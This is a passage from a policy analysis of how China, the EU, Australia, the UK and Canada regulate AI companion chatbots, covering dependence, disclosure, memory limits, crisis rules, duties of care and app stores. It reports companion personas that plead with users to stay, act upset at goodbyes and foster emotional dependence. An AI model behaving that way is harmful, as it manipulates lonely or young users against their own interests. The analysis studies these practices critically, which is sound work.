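In practice, the rule gives him a reminder every two hours and an easy exit. If the provider notices his dependence, he gets another message telling him that his companion is AI. Any further protection depends on how officials interpret "excessive" catering, and they do not appear to have published a penalty or a test case by early December 2026. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told the *People's Daily* Overseas Edition that pop-ups and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has done its duty. Yao would also ask whether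 the design draws users into constant interaction and whether the company acts effectively when it finds a risk.

Vague wording does harm even without enforcement. A company that cannot tell where comfort becomes dependence, and could lose its whole service, will sensibly remove the feature. The July closures are good evidence of this, and they hurt the attached users the rule is meant to protect. Requiring companies to wind personas down gradually would have reduced the harm without weakening the ban.

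The claim that users moved to smaller apps is plausible but has less support. Just Security reports that smaller apps kept running and warns that users could migrate to them, but gives no figures. In November, *Guangming Daily* noted that several Chinese apps still let users create a persona and chat with it, which is lawful for adults. Small apps are not exempt from the rule, since every launch requires a safety assessment. But provincial officials will find it harder to monitor dozens of little-known apps than three famous ones, and a user who has just lost a companion of two years is unlikely to choose a replacement based on its compliance record.

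## The European Union: from transparency duties to a proposed ban on dependence by design

The European Union has no law in force specifically for companion chatbots. Negreiro and Anaç note that several general laws may apply to them, including the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act comes closest to addressing the relationship between a user and a chatbot, because it bans some forms of manipulation and requires providers to tell people that they are talking to a machine. In September 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the KIDS Act, which would go much further, but only for users under 18.

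### Would a clinging companion break the AI Act?

Two bans in article 5 of the AI Act might apply to a companion chatbot that tells its user every night how lonely it will be once he logs off and pleads for ten more minutes. Both have been in force since February 2025, and a breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, sets a test with four elements, and a regulator would have to prove all of them.

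To be banned, a system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. A chatbot's pleading with a user not to leave is not subliminal, since the user reads every word. Most people would call it manipulative, but purpose can be harder to prove. If the system prompt tells the chatbot to make users feel guilty about leaving, the prompt is written evidence of purpose. If the behaviour emerged because the company trained the chatbot on whatever kept people chatting, the company can say that nobody intended it. A regulator could answer that optimising for time spent is enough to show purpose. That argument seems sound, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

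The technique must distort the person's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. An adult who knows he is talking to software may stay out of guilt without being any less informed. The case for impairment is stronger for a 12-year-old who believes the persona will really suffer overnight.

The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is probably the easiest element to prove, because a company can compare how long users keep chatting after a plea to stay and after a plain goodbye.

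The practice must cause **significant harm** or be reasonably likely to, so losing ten minutes to a chatbot would not count. The European consumer organisation BEUC reviewed EU law and tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. Its report, *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), concludes that this requirement often excludes psychological harm, and that it is unclear which companion practices count as manipulative. The wording is broader than that suggests, since the Act's preamble mentions psychological health and harms that accumulate over time, and the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines give the example of a companionship app that makes people emotionally dependent. Proof is the bigger difficulty, because an authority would have to link months of a chatbot's pleading to a user's depression or lost job, with the same thin evidence on causation that weakens the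 American lawsuits.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting a person's vulnerability. A breach is easier to prove in one respect, because the regulator does not have to show a manipulative technique or impaired judgment, though it must still prove significant harm. The vulnerability must come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. A 14-year-old qualifies, and an adult with severe depression might. Loneliness is not listed, and although a lawyer could call it a social situation, the preamble's examples are rather different: extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

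The companion would therefore be most likely to break article 5 if its user were a child or a seriously ill adult and the outcome were grave. The same pleading is probably lawful if the user is a healthy, lonely man of 40. No authority appears to have fined a companion provider under article 5 so far.

### The duty to disclose

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The provider of an app advertised as an AI girlfriend could try to rely on that exception, although under the preamble providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

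This duty is weaker than New York's because it requires only one notice at the start, with no reminder three hours later. Like the other reminders, the notice does little for users who already know they are talking to an AI.

A companion that detects sadness in a user's voice may face heavier duties under the AI Act. The Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight, though the EU has postponed these to December 2027. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so detecting the same sadness in typed messages does not count. This distinction makes little sense for companions, whose users mostly type.

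### What the KIDS Act would require

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. The name stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". Most of the public argument has been about social media, but article 14 deals with chatbots. The fullest account of it is by Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

The proposal defines two kinds of product, "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots", and article 14 covers both if minors can access them. Roeingh finds the boundary between the two hard to predict but thinks it matters little because both have the same duties. Giving them the same duties is an advantage over the American statutes, where much depends on whether ChatGPT fits a definition. It also matches how children behave. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire,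 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, in which 40% of those aged 11 and 12 said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly. Of those in that age group who used generative AI, 14% confided in it.

Article 14 would impose these duties:

- **Dependence:** under article 14(1)(a), providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
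- **Memory:** under article 14(1)(b), a chatbot may not by default draw on a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- **Risk assessment:** providers must assess the risks before they release a chatbot and keep monitoring them afterwards. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from the monitoring.
- **Embedded chatbots:** a social network, video platform or game may not switch a chatbot on automatically for minors, display it prominently or encourage them to use it, and opting out must be easy.

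The ban on dependence has a much lower threshold than article 5 of the AI Act. A regulator would only need to show that a design was likely to create dependence, without proving a manipulative purpose or significant harm. China's rule protects users of all ages, but it can be read as also requiring damage to the user's real relationships. The accounts of the KIDS Act published so far include no such condition.

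Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. That goes further than article 14, which by Roeingh's reading does not ban companionship or emotional engagement. A chatbot could still be kind to a 15-year-old, but its provider would have to judge when kindness becomes unlawful. Roeingh places the grey area where regular use turns into reliance, for example when a chatbot acts upset as the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. New York's and California's laws name tactics like these, whereas the EU would leave providers to identify them. This makes the EU rule harder to evade, but also more difficult to follow.

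Roeingh adds that a chatbot can seem like a friend through steady empathy and agreement alone, without calling itself one. These traits can come from how companies train language models, which article 14 does not expressly address. The same design may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old quite differently.

The exemption for small companies looks like a mistake. Dependence develops over weeks or months, so a provider will often discover it only by monitoring. Small teams make many of the specialist companion apps, which are the products most likely to cause dependence.

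### Who would enforce it, and against whom

Accounts of the proposal differ on which companies it covers. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports that the requirements apply to "very large online platforms", which the Digital Services Act defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Few specialist companion apps, if any, can be that big. Roeingh's account suggests a wider scope and is more convincing, because exempting small enterprises from one duty would be pointless if article 14 applied only to platforms that large. The most likely explanation is that article 14 applies to companies of every size, while the Commission itself mainly supervises the largest services.

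According to LaCasse, that supervision would require very large platforms to submit compliance plans to the Commission, have an independent auditor review new products and pay a fee towards the cost. The Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue. By comparison, the Garante took more than two years to fine Luka after its urgent order, which applied only in Italy.

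Social networks and video platforms would have to verify the age of anyone opening an account. A senior EU official told Euractiv that chatbots and AI assistants would need some method of age assurance, which could include inferring age from behaviour or bank card details. Article 14 covers only chatbots that minors can access, so a provider that reliably kept minors out would presumably fall outside it. Some companion companies may well prefer excluding minors to redesigning their characters.

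### The memory problem

The proposal's two aims, preventing dependence and keeping children safe, conflict most directly over memory. A companion that remembers yesterday's argument and a favourite song can seem to know its user. According to the proposal's recital 32, persistent memory lets a system gather sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. If the companion doesn't remember a child's earlier conversations, the relationship has less to build on.

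But a persona that doesn't retain a user's favourite song may also fail to retain a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. As with New York's memory limit, a girl who spoke of suicide on Monday could ask about pills on Tuesday and get a plain factual answer.

The safety exception is meant for this case, and it makes the EU's rule better than New York's, which has no exception. To apply it, though, a provider has to know which of a child's past messages matter for safety, which requires keeping the messages, or at least scanning them when they arrive and storing a note. One workable design would be a separate safety record showing that a user disclosed suicidal intent on Monday. The software could use the record to answer Tuesday's question carefully and provide a crisis line, while the persona would have no access to anything else she had confided. Such a record would be health data about a child,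 which the GDPR protects strictly.

This works for an explicit statement but less well for signs spread over several days. A boy might mention on Monday that he skipped lunch, on Wednesday that he feels fat and on Friday that he has started running before school. Together these messages suggest an eating disorder, but no single one is alarming enough to make storing it clearly "necessary" for safety. The Commission's own reason for regulating relationships is that harmless-looking exchanges can add up to harm, and a chatbot that keeps nothing from previous days cannot detect such a pattern.

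Forgetting also has smaller drawbacks. The duty covers general-purpose chatbots, so by default one used as a maths tutor could not recall which kind of equation a pupil got wrong last week. A child with a painful secret would have to explain it again each time, or might stop telling the chatbot about it. Some adults would welcome that if the child then told a person.

The rule may also have a loophole, because it concerns *previous* interactions and a user can keep one conversation open for weeks. Unless the final text defines when an interaction ends, a provider could encourage children never to start a new chat, and the persona would retain everything they had typed.

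### Minimum ages: Parliament, the expert panel and the Commission

The European Parliament called for a simpler rule in a non-binding resolution of November 2025: a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent consents (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The Commission considered something similar. Two days before the Commission launched its proposal, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* reported on a draft that would have restricted chatbots for under-15s. The proposal the Commission adopted treats chatbots differently from social media and appears to set no minimum age for them.

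| | Social media | AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's resolution, November 2025 | 16, or 13 with a parent's consent | 16, or 13 with a parent's consent |
| Draft reported on 15 September 2026 | 15 | 15 |
| Commission's proposal, 17 September 2026 | 15; limited accounts through a parent from 13 | No minimum age; design duties towards under-18s |

There is a good argument for the Commission's version because its design duties would protect children until they turn 18, whereas a ban for under-16s would stop protecting them at 16. It would also leave lonely children with chatbots to talk to. But it depends on a standard that nobody yet knows how to apply, while an age limit is at least clear. Parliament can press for its version because the Act cannot pass without its agreement.

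An expert panel on children's online safety also fed into the proposal. Its co-chairs reported in July 2026, and the Commission lists their report among its evidence. That month, Euronews' *EU online child safety rules go hard on platforms, soft on parents* (2026) described the EU's plans as demanding much of platforms and little of parents. The KIDS Act also demands much of platforms, but the clearest contrast is that it gives parents a substantial role. A child of 13 or 14 can have a social media account only through a parent's account. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the act puts parents "back in the driving seat". The French survey suggests that many parents are unaware of their children's AI use. Parents thought that 26% of 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI every week, compared with the 40% that the children reported.

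### Objections, and the stage the proposal has reached

Several critics think the Commission wrote the Act too fast. Marsh (2026) argues in *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking* that the Commission rushed to have a text ready for von der Leyen's annual address. The published impact analysis still contains struck-through text and an unfinished list of health benefits. The legal scholar Michael Veale, whom Marsh quotes, calls the drafting "little short of chaotic" and wants the Commission to withdraw the proposal and start again.

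Marsh argues that the analysis plays down the costs of limiting children's access and picks favourable evidence, though he does not oppose such limits. The analysis presents a Eurobarometer survey as support for age limits, but the teenagers surveyed preferred better enforcement of existing rules, by 48% to 45%. It also accepts that restrictions might make life harder for some marginalised young people, including LGBTQ+ children, but asserts that they are likely to gain more than others overall. If that is wrong, a correction may have to wait for the review planned for 2030. The point also applies to companion chatbots, since a gay teenager in a hostile family may have reasons his classmates lack for confiding in software.

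Groups that usually disagree share an objection about privacy. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schmon (2026) says in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the Act would expand intrusive age verification and undermine all users' privacy. BEUC's director, Agustín Reyna, agrees that children need better protection but told *The New York Times* that age verification is no "silver bullet". CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, warned that a store of identity documents and family links would attract criminals, and that the Act duplicates existing law. The Commission's answer is an app that tells a service only whether the user is old enough. This would address much of the concern about stored documents, but it does less to protect privacy when chatbots guess a user's age from behaviour, because they have to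 analyse everyone's conversations.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, mostly wants the chatbot rules made firmer. Its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes a single framework for companions and general chatbots, and says existing EU law does not adequately address emotional dependency or harmful replies in a crisis. The five recommendations focus on article 14 and the provisions that determine its scope and effect. They aim to make the protections clearly defined, independently verified, enforceable, and directed at the most serious risks to children. Independent verification is perhaps the most useful of these, because a company that assesses whether its own character creates dependence has an incentive to find that it does not.

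The KIDS Act is still a proposal, so no provider has to comply with article 14 yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, public feedback closed on 26 November 2026, and the Commission will summarise the responses for Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. Those two bodies must agree on the text before it becomes law, and they can amend it, so the wording of article 14 could change a good deal.

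### Adults and the Digital Fairness Act

The KIDS Act would do almost nothing for adults. The Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law, might help them. Reuters' *EU targets social media ‘addictive design’ with new child protection rules* (2026) reported that von der Leyen spoke in May 2026 of tighter rules on addictive design under the Act. Telos, in *Protecting children’s minds*, expected the Commission to present a draft in December and Parliament to work on it through 2027. As of 5 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have formally proposed the Act. There is no official text, so the Act does not yet contain any rule on the emotional manipulation of adults.

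Goutbeek, a fellow at the European Policy Centre think tank in Brussels, argues that existing EU law is insufficient for companion chatbots and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act (Goutbeek, 2026). Goutbeek sees the chatbots' design and the business reasons for building emotional connection as central to the problem.

Until then, adults have to rely mainly on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that lead an average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise make. The Commission interprets that phrase to include a decision to keep using a free service, so the directive might cover the nightly pleading, and a consumer authority would not have to prove significant harm. This route is more promising than article 5 of the AI Act, but the authority would still have to show that the pleading amounts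 to undue influence, or that it misleads a user who knows they are talking to software. BEUC considers the directive, the AI Act and the GDPR promising in principle but of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency.

The Commission could start with a narrower rule than a ban on dependence. China already requires companion chatbots to let users leave promptly when they ask. Compliance with an EU version would be easy to test, and regulators would not have to decide how much affection a chatbot may show an adult.

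## Safety codes and duties of care in Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada

While the EU debates the KIDS Act, Australia has had binding safety rules for chatbots since March 2026. They come from a code under a general online-safety law that also covers pornographic websites and file-hosting services. The United Kingdom has a comparable law, but many chatbots fall outside it. Canada's government has introduced a bill that would regulate chatbots by name. So far, the three countries have mostly written lists of specific measures, although people often describe laws of this type as a duty of care, which means a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, without a closed list of measures.

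### How an Australian code works

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 leaves much of the detail to industry codes. Industry bodies draft a code for their part of the internet, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online-safety regulator, decides whether to register it. A registered code binds every company in that part of the industry. If a draft is too weak, the Commissioner can write a binding standard instead. Companies usually know better than legislators which safeguards are feasible, but Fraser and colleagues warn that working closely with industry may lead the regulator to adopt its views.

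Companion chatbots come under the code for "designated internet services", one of Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes. Most of these codes took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The duties depend on what a service can produce, not on whether the provider markets it as a companion.

The provider must first assess in writing how likely its service is to generate restricted material, such as pornography, instructions for violence, or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Suitably qualified people have to do the assessment, and they must consider how many users are children. The result determines what the provider has to do:

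- **High risk:** it must check users' ages, control access and monitor whether these measures work.
- **Medium risk:** it may either check ages or add safeguards against restricted material, which it must test and update regularly.

A companion app that offers erotic role-play would presumably be high-risk. An app that filters out sexual content could serve a 14-year-old without an age check, if the filters work. According to eSafety, the codes also require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental-health information.

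An affectionate companion that never produces restricted material could get a low risk rating however attached its users become. Fraser and colleagues think dependence could be covered by further guidance on what a risk assessment must consider, which the code allows. This would be quicker than amending a statute, but it would extend the code beyond its focus on restricted material.

The code also applies to platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They must make their customers comply with Australian law and the code, take complaints and report to the Commissioner. This is useful because small companion companies often build on other people's models. Chub AI, for example, ran entirely on models that online communities had adapted.

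A company faces the largest penalties if it disobeys the Commissioner's direction to comply. eSafety puts the maximum at A$49.5 million, while Fraser and colleagues give A$49.9 million.

### What four companion companies told eSafety

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices asking Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI how they were meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the government's statement of the steps online services should take. The answers cover July to September 2025, before the new code took effect, so the gaps they revealed were not breaches of the code.

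None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or on users' own statements about their age.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | None |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No; it did not try to detect it |
| Action against users below its minimum age | Permanent ban or suspension | None | Permanent ban or suspension | Permanent ban or suspension |
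| Later change in Australia | Age checks; no chat for under-18s | Chat only for paying subscribers | Promise of further age checks | Service blocked |

Nomi gave users who repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material only a seven-day suspension. When Australians searched Chub AI for certain companions, the service told them that the law restricted some content in their country and advised them to use a VPN, software that can hide a user's location.

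Character.AI had the most safeguards, including a separate model for minors and a notice after an hour of use. It also confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide in three months, compared with 28 at Chai and two at Nomi. These figures are weak evidence of which service was safest, because Character.AI was much larger and Chub AI's terms of service did not mention self-harm, so its users had no rule on self-harm to report breaches of.

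eSafety asked whether the companies told users how long they had been chatting or encouraged them to seek help elsewhere. But most of its questions concerned illegal or age-restricted material, testing and staffing. The answers therefore reveal little about whether the characters encouraged dependence.

eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. It found that 8% had used a companion and 79% had used either a companion or a general assistant. Of that larger group, 22% had chatted about their feelings or the challenges in their lives. This supports Australia's decision to cover general-purpose chatbots in the same code.

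The companies' later changes are hard to attribute to one cause. eSafety said in its press release that Chub AI withdrew after the notices, but its full report dates the block to 1 October 2025, two weeks before eSafety sent them. Earlier contact with the regulator may have prompted the decision. (Users can easily evade the block with a VPN, which the company had recommended.) Character.AI was also under pressure from American lawsuits. The code's influence is clearest at Chai, which told eSafety that it offered no free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before most of the codes took effect. Requiring a subscription will deter many children but doesn't verify users' ages.

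eSafety does not appear to have fined a companion provider under the code as of December 2026. Some Australian politicians want to go further and extend the country's social media ban for under-16s to chatbots, The Star reported.

### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 was written for social media and search engines, and whether it covers a chatbot depends on technical features that matter little to users. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. According to its *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), the Act doesn't apply to a chatbot that talks only with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom therefore could not use the Act against such a companion even if the chatbot encouraged a 13-year-old to starve herself.

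Adding web search could bring the same companion partly within the Act. The duties on illegal and harmful content would cover only what the chatbot found through the search. The Act also covers content that users share with one another, so a service where people publish their characters and chats is more likely to fall within it.

Ofcom has used the rules on pornography against one companion provider. On 15 January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Novi Ltd, which runs the AI character site Joi.com, used "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from pornographic content (Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026)). The service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). If Ofcom finds a failure, it must issue a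 provisional decision and let Novi respond before making a final one. It does not appear to have announced a result. If the final decision goes against Novi, the company could comply by checking ages, without changing its characters.

The UK government accepted in 2026 that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to chatbots. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, described a new power that would let ministers bring unregulated AI services under the Act and require those services to reduce risks. Parliament included the power in the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to Osborne Clarke. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act received assent at about the same time. Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expects the government to use powers from both new Acts to regulate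 chatbots.

These powers let ministers respond to new products without waiting years for another Act. But the powers themselves place no duties on providers, and no regulations closing the gap appear to be in force as of early December 2026. Ofcom is still studying AI companions. On 24 November it published a discussion paper on them, alongside research that found both children and adults using chatbots for companionship (Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026)).

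### Canada's chatbot bill

House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, avoids Britain's problem because it defines a chatbot by what it can be used for. It covers publicly available AI systems that are "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, including friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support. That definition would include ChatGPT as well as Replika.

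However, only "regulated" services would have duties. A service would be regulated if its number of users reached a threshold that the government has yet to set, or if the government decided that it posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. The second criterion matters for companion chatbots because even a small app can have very attached users.

The operator of a regulated chatbot would have to take adequate measures against seven kinds of harmful content, including content that induces a child to self-harm. It would also have to reduce the risk of certain harmful behaviours:

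- posing as a human in a way likely to mislead the user;
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice on that basis;
- using manipulative techniques to encourage an emotional attachment in a way that may lead the user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality;
- encouraging suicide, self-harm or serious violence.

The rule on attachment protects adults as well as children. A persona that acts hurt whenever an adult logs off to see friends could well break it, and the regulator would not have to prove significant harm, which the EU's AI Act requires. A persona that is only warm and always available probably would not break the rule, because a breach requires a manipulative technique. Operators would also have a defence if they had exercised due diligence, so one bad reply would not automatically make a careful company liable.

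The bill's crisis rule is stricter than its American counterparts. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously harm someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a service where a human is available at that moment. China dropped the guarantee of a route to a person from its final rule. But someone who has struggled to confide such thoughts may experience the interruption as a rejection, and the bill does not specify whether or how the conversation may resume.

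Operators would also have to publish a digital safety plan that describes the risks, the measures they take against them and how well those measures work. The plan would have to summarise any research the company has done into design features that pose a risk of significant psychological harm. This requirement could reveal what companies know about dependence, although the public version may omit confidential information. It also gives companies a reason not to do the research. A separate provision would let accredited researchers obtain data from operators, which could partly compensate if companies do less research themselves.

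A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules. It could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Defying one of its orders could bring a fine of up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue.

As of 5 December 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Much of the debate has been about hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. The ban would not apply to chatbots.

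Geist (2026) criticises the government in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations and relying on a regulator that does not exist. During the debate, a Conservative MP cited the government's estimate that the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin work. The criticism also applies to the chatbot rules, because regulations would set the user threshold, the design features that protect children and any further harmful behaviours.

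### What a duty of care adds to a list

The Canadian bill imposes a "duty to act responsibly", which it defines as complying with the bill's specific sections and with orders to share data with researchers. This is narrower than the new duty of care that MediaPolicy.ca calls the bill's centrepiece. An operator that met those requirements would fulfil its duty even if it knew that its chatbot was harming people in some other way. It would have to deal with that harm only if the government added a requirement by regulation.

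A true duty of care would make the provider responsible for harms that nobody had listed. After an injury, a court or regulator would ask whether the provider should have foreseen it and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent it. Completing a checklist would be good evidence of care, but not conclusive.

Suppose a companion app sends users a message each morning saying how much the persona missed them. The company's tests show that the message mainly brings back people who already chat for five hours a day, and many of them tell customer support that they are losing sleep and missing work. The Australian code does not cover this message. Canada's attachment rule might, if a regulator could show that the message was manipulative and might encourage users to withdraw. Under a duty of care, the company would have to respond to what it had learned, perhaps by no longer sending the message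 to heavy users. It could not safely avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate, because the test of foreseeability includes what a reasonable company would have discovered.

The duty could also cover how a service ends. Doubao, for example, closed its users' personas at short notice. A company that knows its users are attached can foresee that a sudden closure will distress some of them, so reasonable care might require it to give longer notice, provide users with a copy of their chats and wind the service down gradually.

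Even under the duty, someone would have to prove that a harm was foreseeable and that a reasonable company would have acted differently, which is difficult because there is little research on emotional dependence. American families face a similar difficulty when they sue over defective design. But a regulator enforcing a statutory duty could at least demand a company's test results and order changes before anyone died.

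### The argument from power

Fraser and colleagues base their case for an open-ended duty on the power that providers hold over users' intimate lives. A provider decides how affectionate a persona is, what it remembers and whether it continues to exist. The provider also profits from the user's reliance, while the user's family and public services bear much of the burden if that reliance causes harm. Some users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI made ChatGPT less emotive, and Replika's provider met a similar reaction when it tried to address overdependence.

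The paper argues that rules against particular risks leave this imbalance in place. It describes Australia's code as the most coherent current framework, but still a set of separate obligations rather than a direct response to providers' power. It notes that many areas of law, including employment and consumer law, place obligations on people who benefit from the reliance of those with less power. The paper proposes a duty on providers to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. Specific rules would continue alongside this duty, and companies and regulators would develop guidance together.

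This is a good argument for giving providers substantial obligations, but it is less conclusive about what form those obligations should take. Employment law also deals with unequal power, and it combines a general duty to keep workers safe with many precise rules on hours, pay and notice. If a legislature knows that a companion chatbot should let users leave when they ask, it can write a rule requiring that. A general duty is most valuable for harms that nobody has anticipated or that only the company can see.

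Preventing harm and serving someone's best interests are also different obligations. A shop must keep its floor safe to walk on, but it need not consider whether a customer would be better off not buying anything. A best-interests duty resembles the duty of a lawyer or trustee. It might require a companion chatbot company to encourage a paying user to spend less time with its product, even before any sign of harm.

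### Objections to an open-ended duty

Providers would object that they could not predict what the duty required. Fraser and colleagues expect this objection and answer that courts already use concepts such as reasonableness to limit liability. Courts do so for doctors and carmakers, who can consult professional standards, technical tests and decades of judgments, but companion companies have little such guidance. For example, two competent psychologists might disagree about whether a persona should tell a lonely user that it looks forward to their chats.

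Official guidance would help, but it is hard to decide how much legal protection companies should get for following it. If following it guarantees protection from liability, the duty becomes another list of specific rules. According to the paper, this happened in the UK, which first aimed for a broad duty of care and then legislated fairly specific rules. Without any protection, companies still wouldn't know whether they had met their duty. A reasonable compromise would be to presume that a company following the guidance had met its duty, unless it knew or should have known that its product was causing serious harm. This would give companies a predictable standard for ordinary design decisions without letting them ignore their own evidence of harm.

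Companies might also remove too much. MediaPolicy.ca reports that free-speech advocates in Canada fear "censorship-by-proxy", in which large fines push platforms to take down lawful posts. A companion chatbot company facing such fines might make its characters cold or have them end conversations at the first mention of sadness. The Canadian bill increases this risk in one respect. It specifies that social media companies' main duty on harmful content does not require them to limit expression unreasonably or disproportionately, but it does not repeat this safeguard in the equivalent duty for chatbots. The Commission would still have to consider freedom of expression when writing regulations and guidelines, but this is weaker protection.

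China's persona closures show that the fear of over-removal is realistic when vague rules come with the threat of losing a whole service. But specific rules can have the same effect. Canada's crisis rule is quite precise, and it still gives companies an incentive to interrupt anyone who sounds despairing. A duty of care has an advantage here, because abandoning a distressed user can itself be careless. If regulators took harm from withdrawal as seriously as harm from the chatbot's replies, a company could not assume that silence was always the safest response.

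The hardest objection to answer is that judges would end up deciding what a good relationship is. A man who spends every evening with a persona may have considered seeing more of his friends and prefer the persona, or illness may have left him with few alternatives. A judge deciding his best interests could easily replace the man's view of his own life with what many people would say, that he should see his friends more. Fraser and colleagues themselves caution against treating attachment to a chatbot as a disorder, and note that psychologists dispute whether "dependency" is the right word for it.

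A duty limited to reasonable care largely avoids this. The judge could ask whether the company had evidence that a feature was harming users and how it responded, without deciding whether the man spent his evenings well. The judge would still have to make some judgments about relationships, since social isolation can be both a harm and a choice. Courts should be reluctant to find harm when an informed adult says he is content, and more willing to find it when he has tried to leave and the product has made that difficult.

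## App stores and age checks as points of control

A regulator can enforce a duty of care only against a company it can reach, and many companies that make companion chatbots are small and foreign. A week before Australia's chatbot rules took effect in March 2026, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products (*Exclusive-Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*, 2026). It found that nine had introduced or announced age checks, another 11 had content filters or planned to block Australians, and the other 30 had taken no visible step. The rules required companion chatbots to publish an email address for reporting breaches, and one in six did not.

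Regulators can ask Apple or Google to restrict a chatbot app even when they cannot locate its developer. Most people install phone apps through Apple's App Store or Google Play, and either company can refuse an app, change its age rating or remove it in one country while offering it elsewhere. Australia's eSafety Commissioner told Reuters that it might act through app stores and search engines if chatbot companies did not comply.

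Documented cases of a store removing or re-rating a companion app are hard to find. As of early December 2026, eSafety does not appear to have used this power against a companion app. In the clearest withdrawals, the companies acted themselves: Luka blocked Replika in Italy, Chub AI blocked Australians, and HammerAI initially said it would block them too.

### What laws require of app stores

China's rule is the only one of these laws that gives stores a duty specific to companion apps. Before listing a companion app, a store must verify that it has completed its safety assessment and filing. If the store finds a violation, it must act, for example by refusing, suspending or removing the app, according to Latham & Watkins. The risk of being kept out of stores probably motivates small companies more than China's low fines do, since an app that no store will list has few users.

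In Australia, app stores must check a user's age before allowing a download of an app rated 18+, under the Australian Telecommunications Alliance, DIGI and IGEA's *App Distribution Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025). A store may use other measures if age checks are impracticable or a written assessment finds little risk of children downloading such apps. The duty to check ages began on 9 September 2026, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). Stores must also review apps before release and consider whether developers' own ratings are appropriate, given the potential for pornography, self-harm material or simulated gambling.

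The industry bodies that drafted the code point out that a store cannot see content that an app loads after installation. This seriously limits the review of companion chatbots, because their replies come from a server and the provider can rewrite the persona's instructions the day after a reviewer tests the app. The code also gives stores no particular reason to assign an adult rating to an affectionate but non-sexual persona, however attached its users become.

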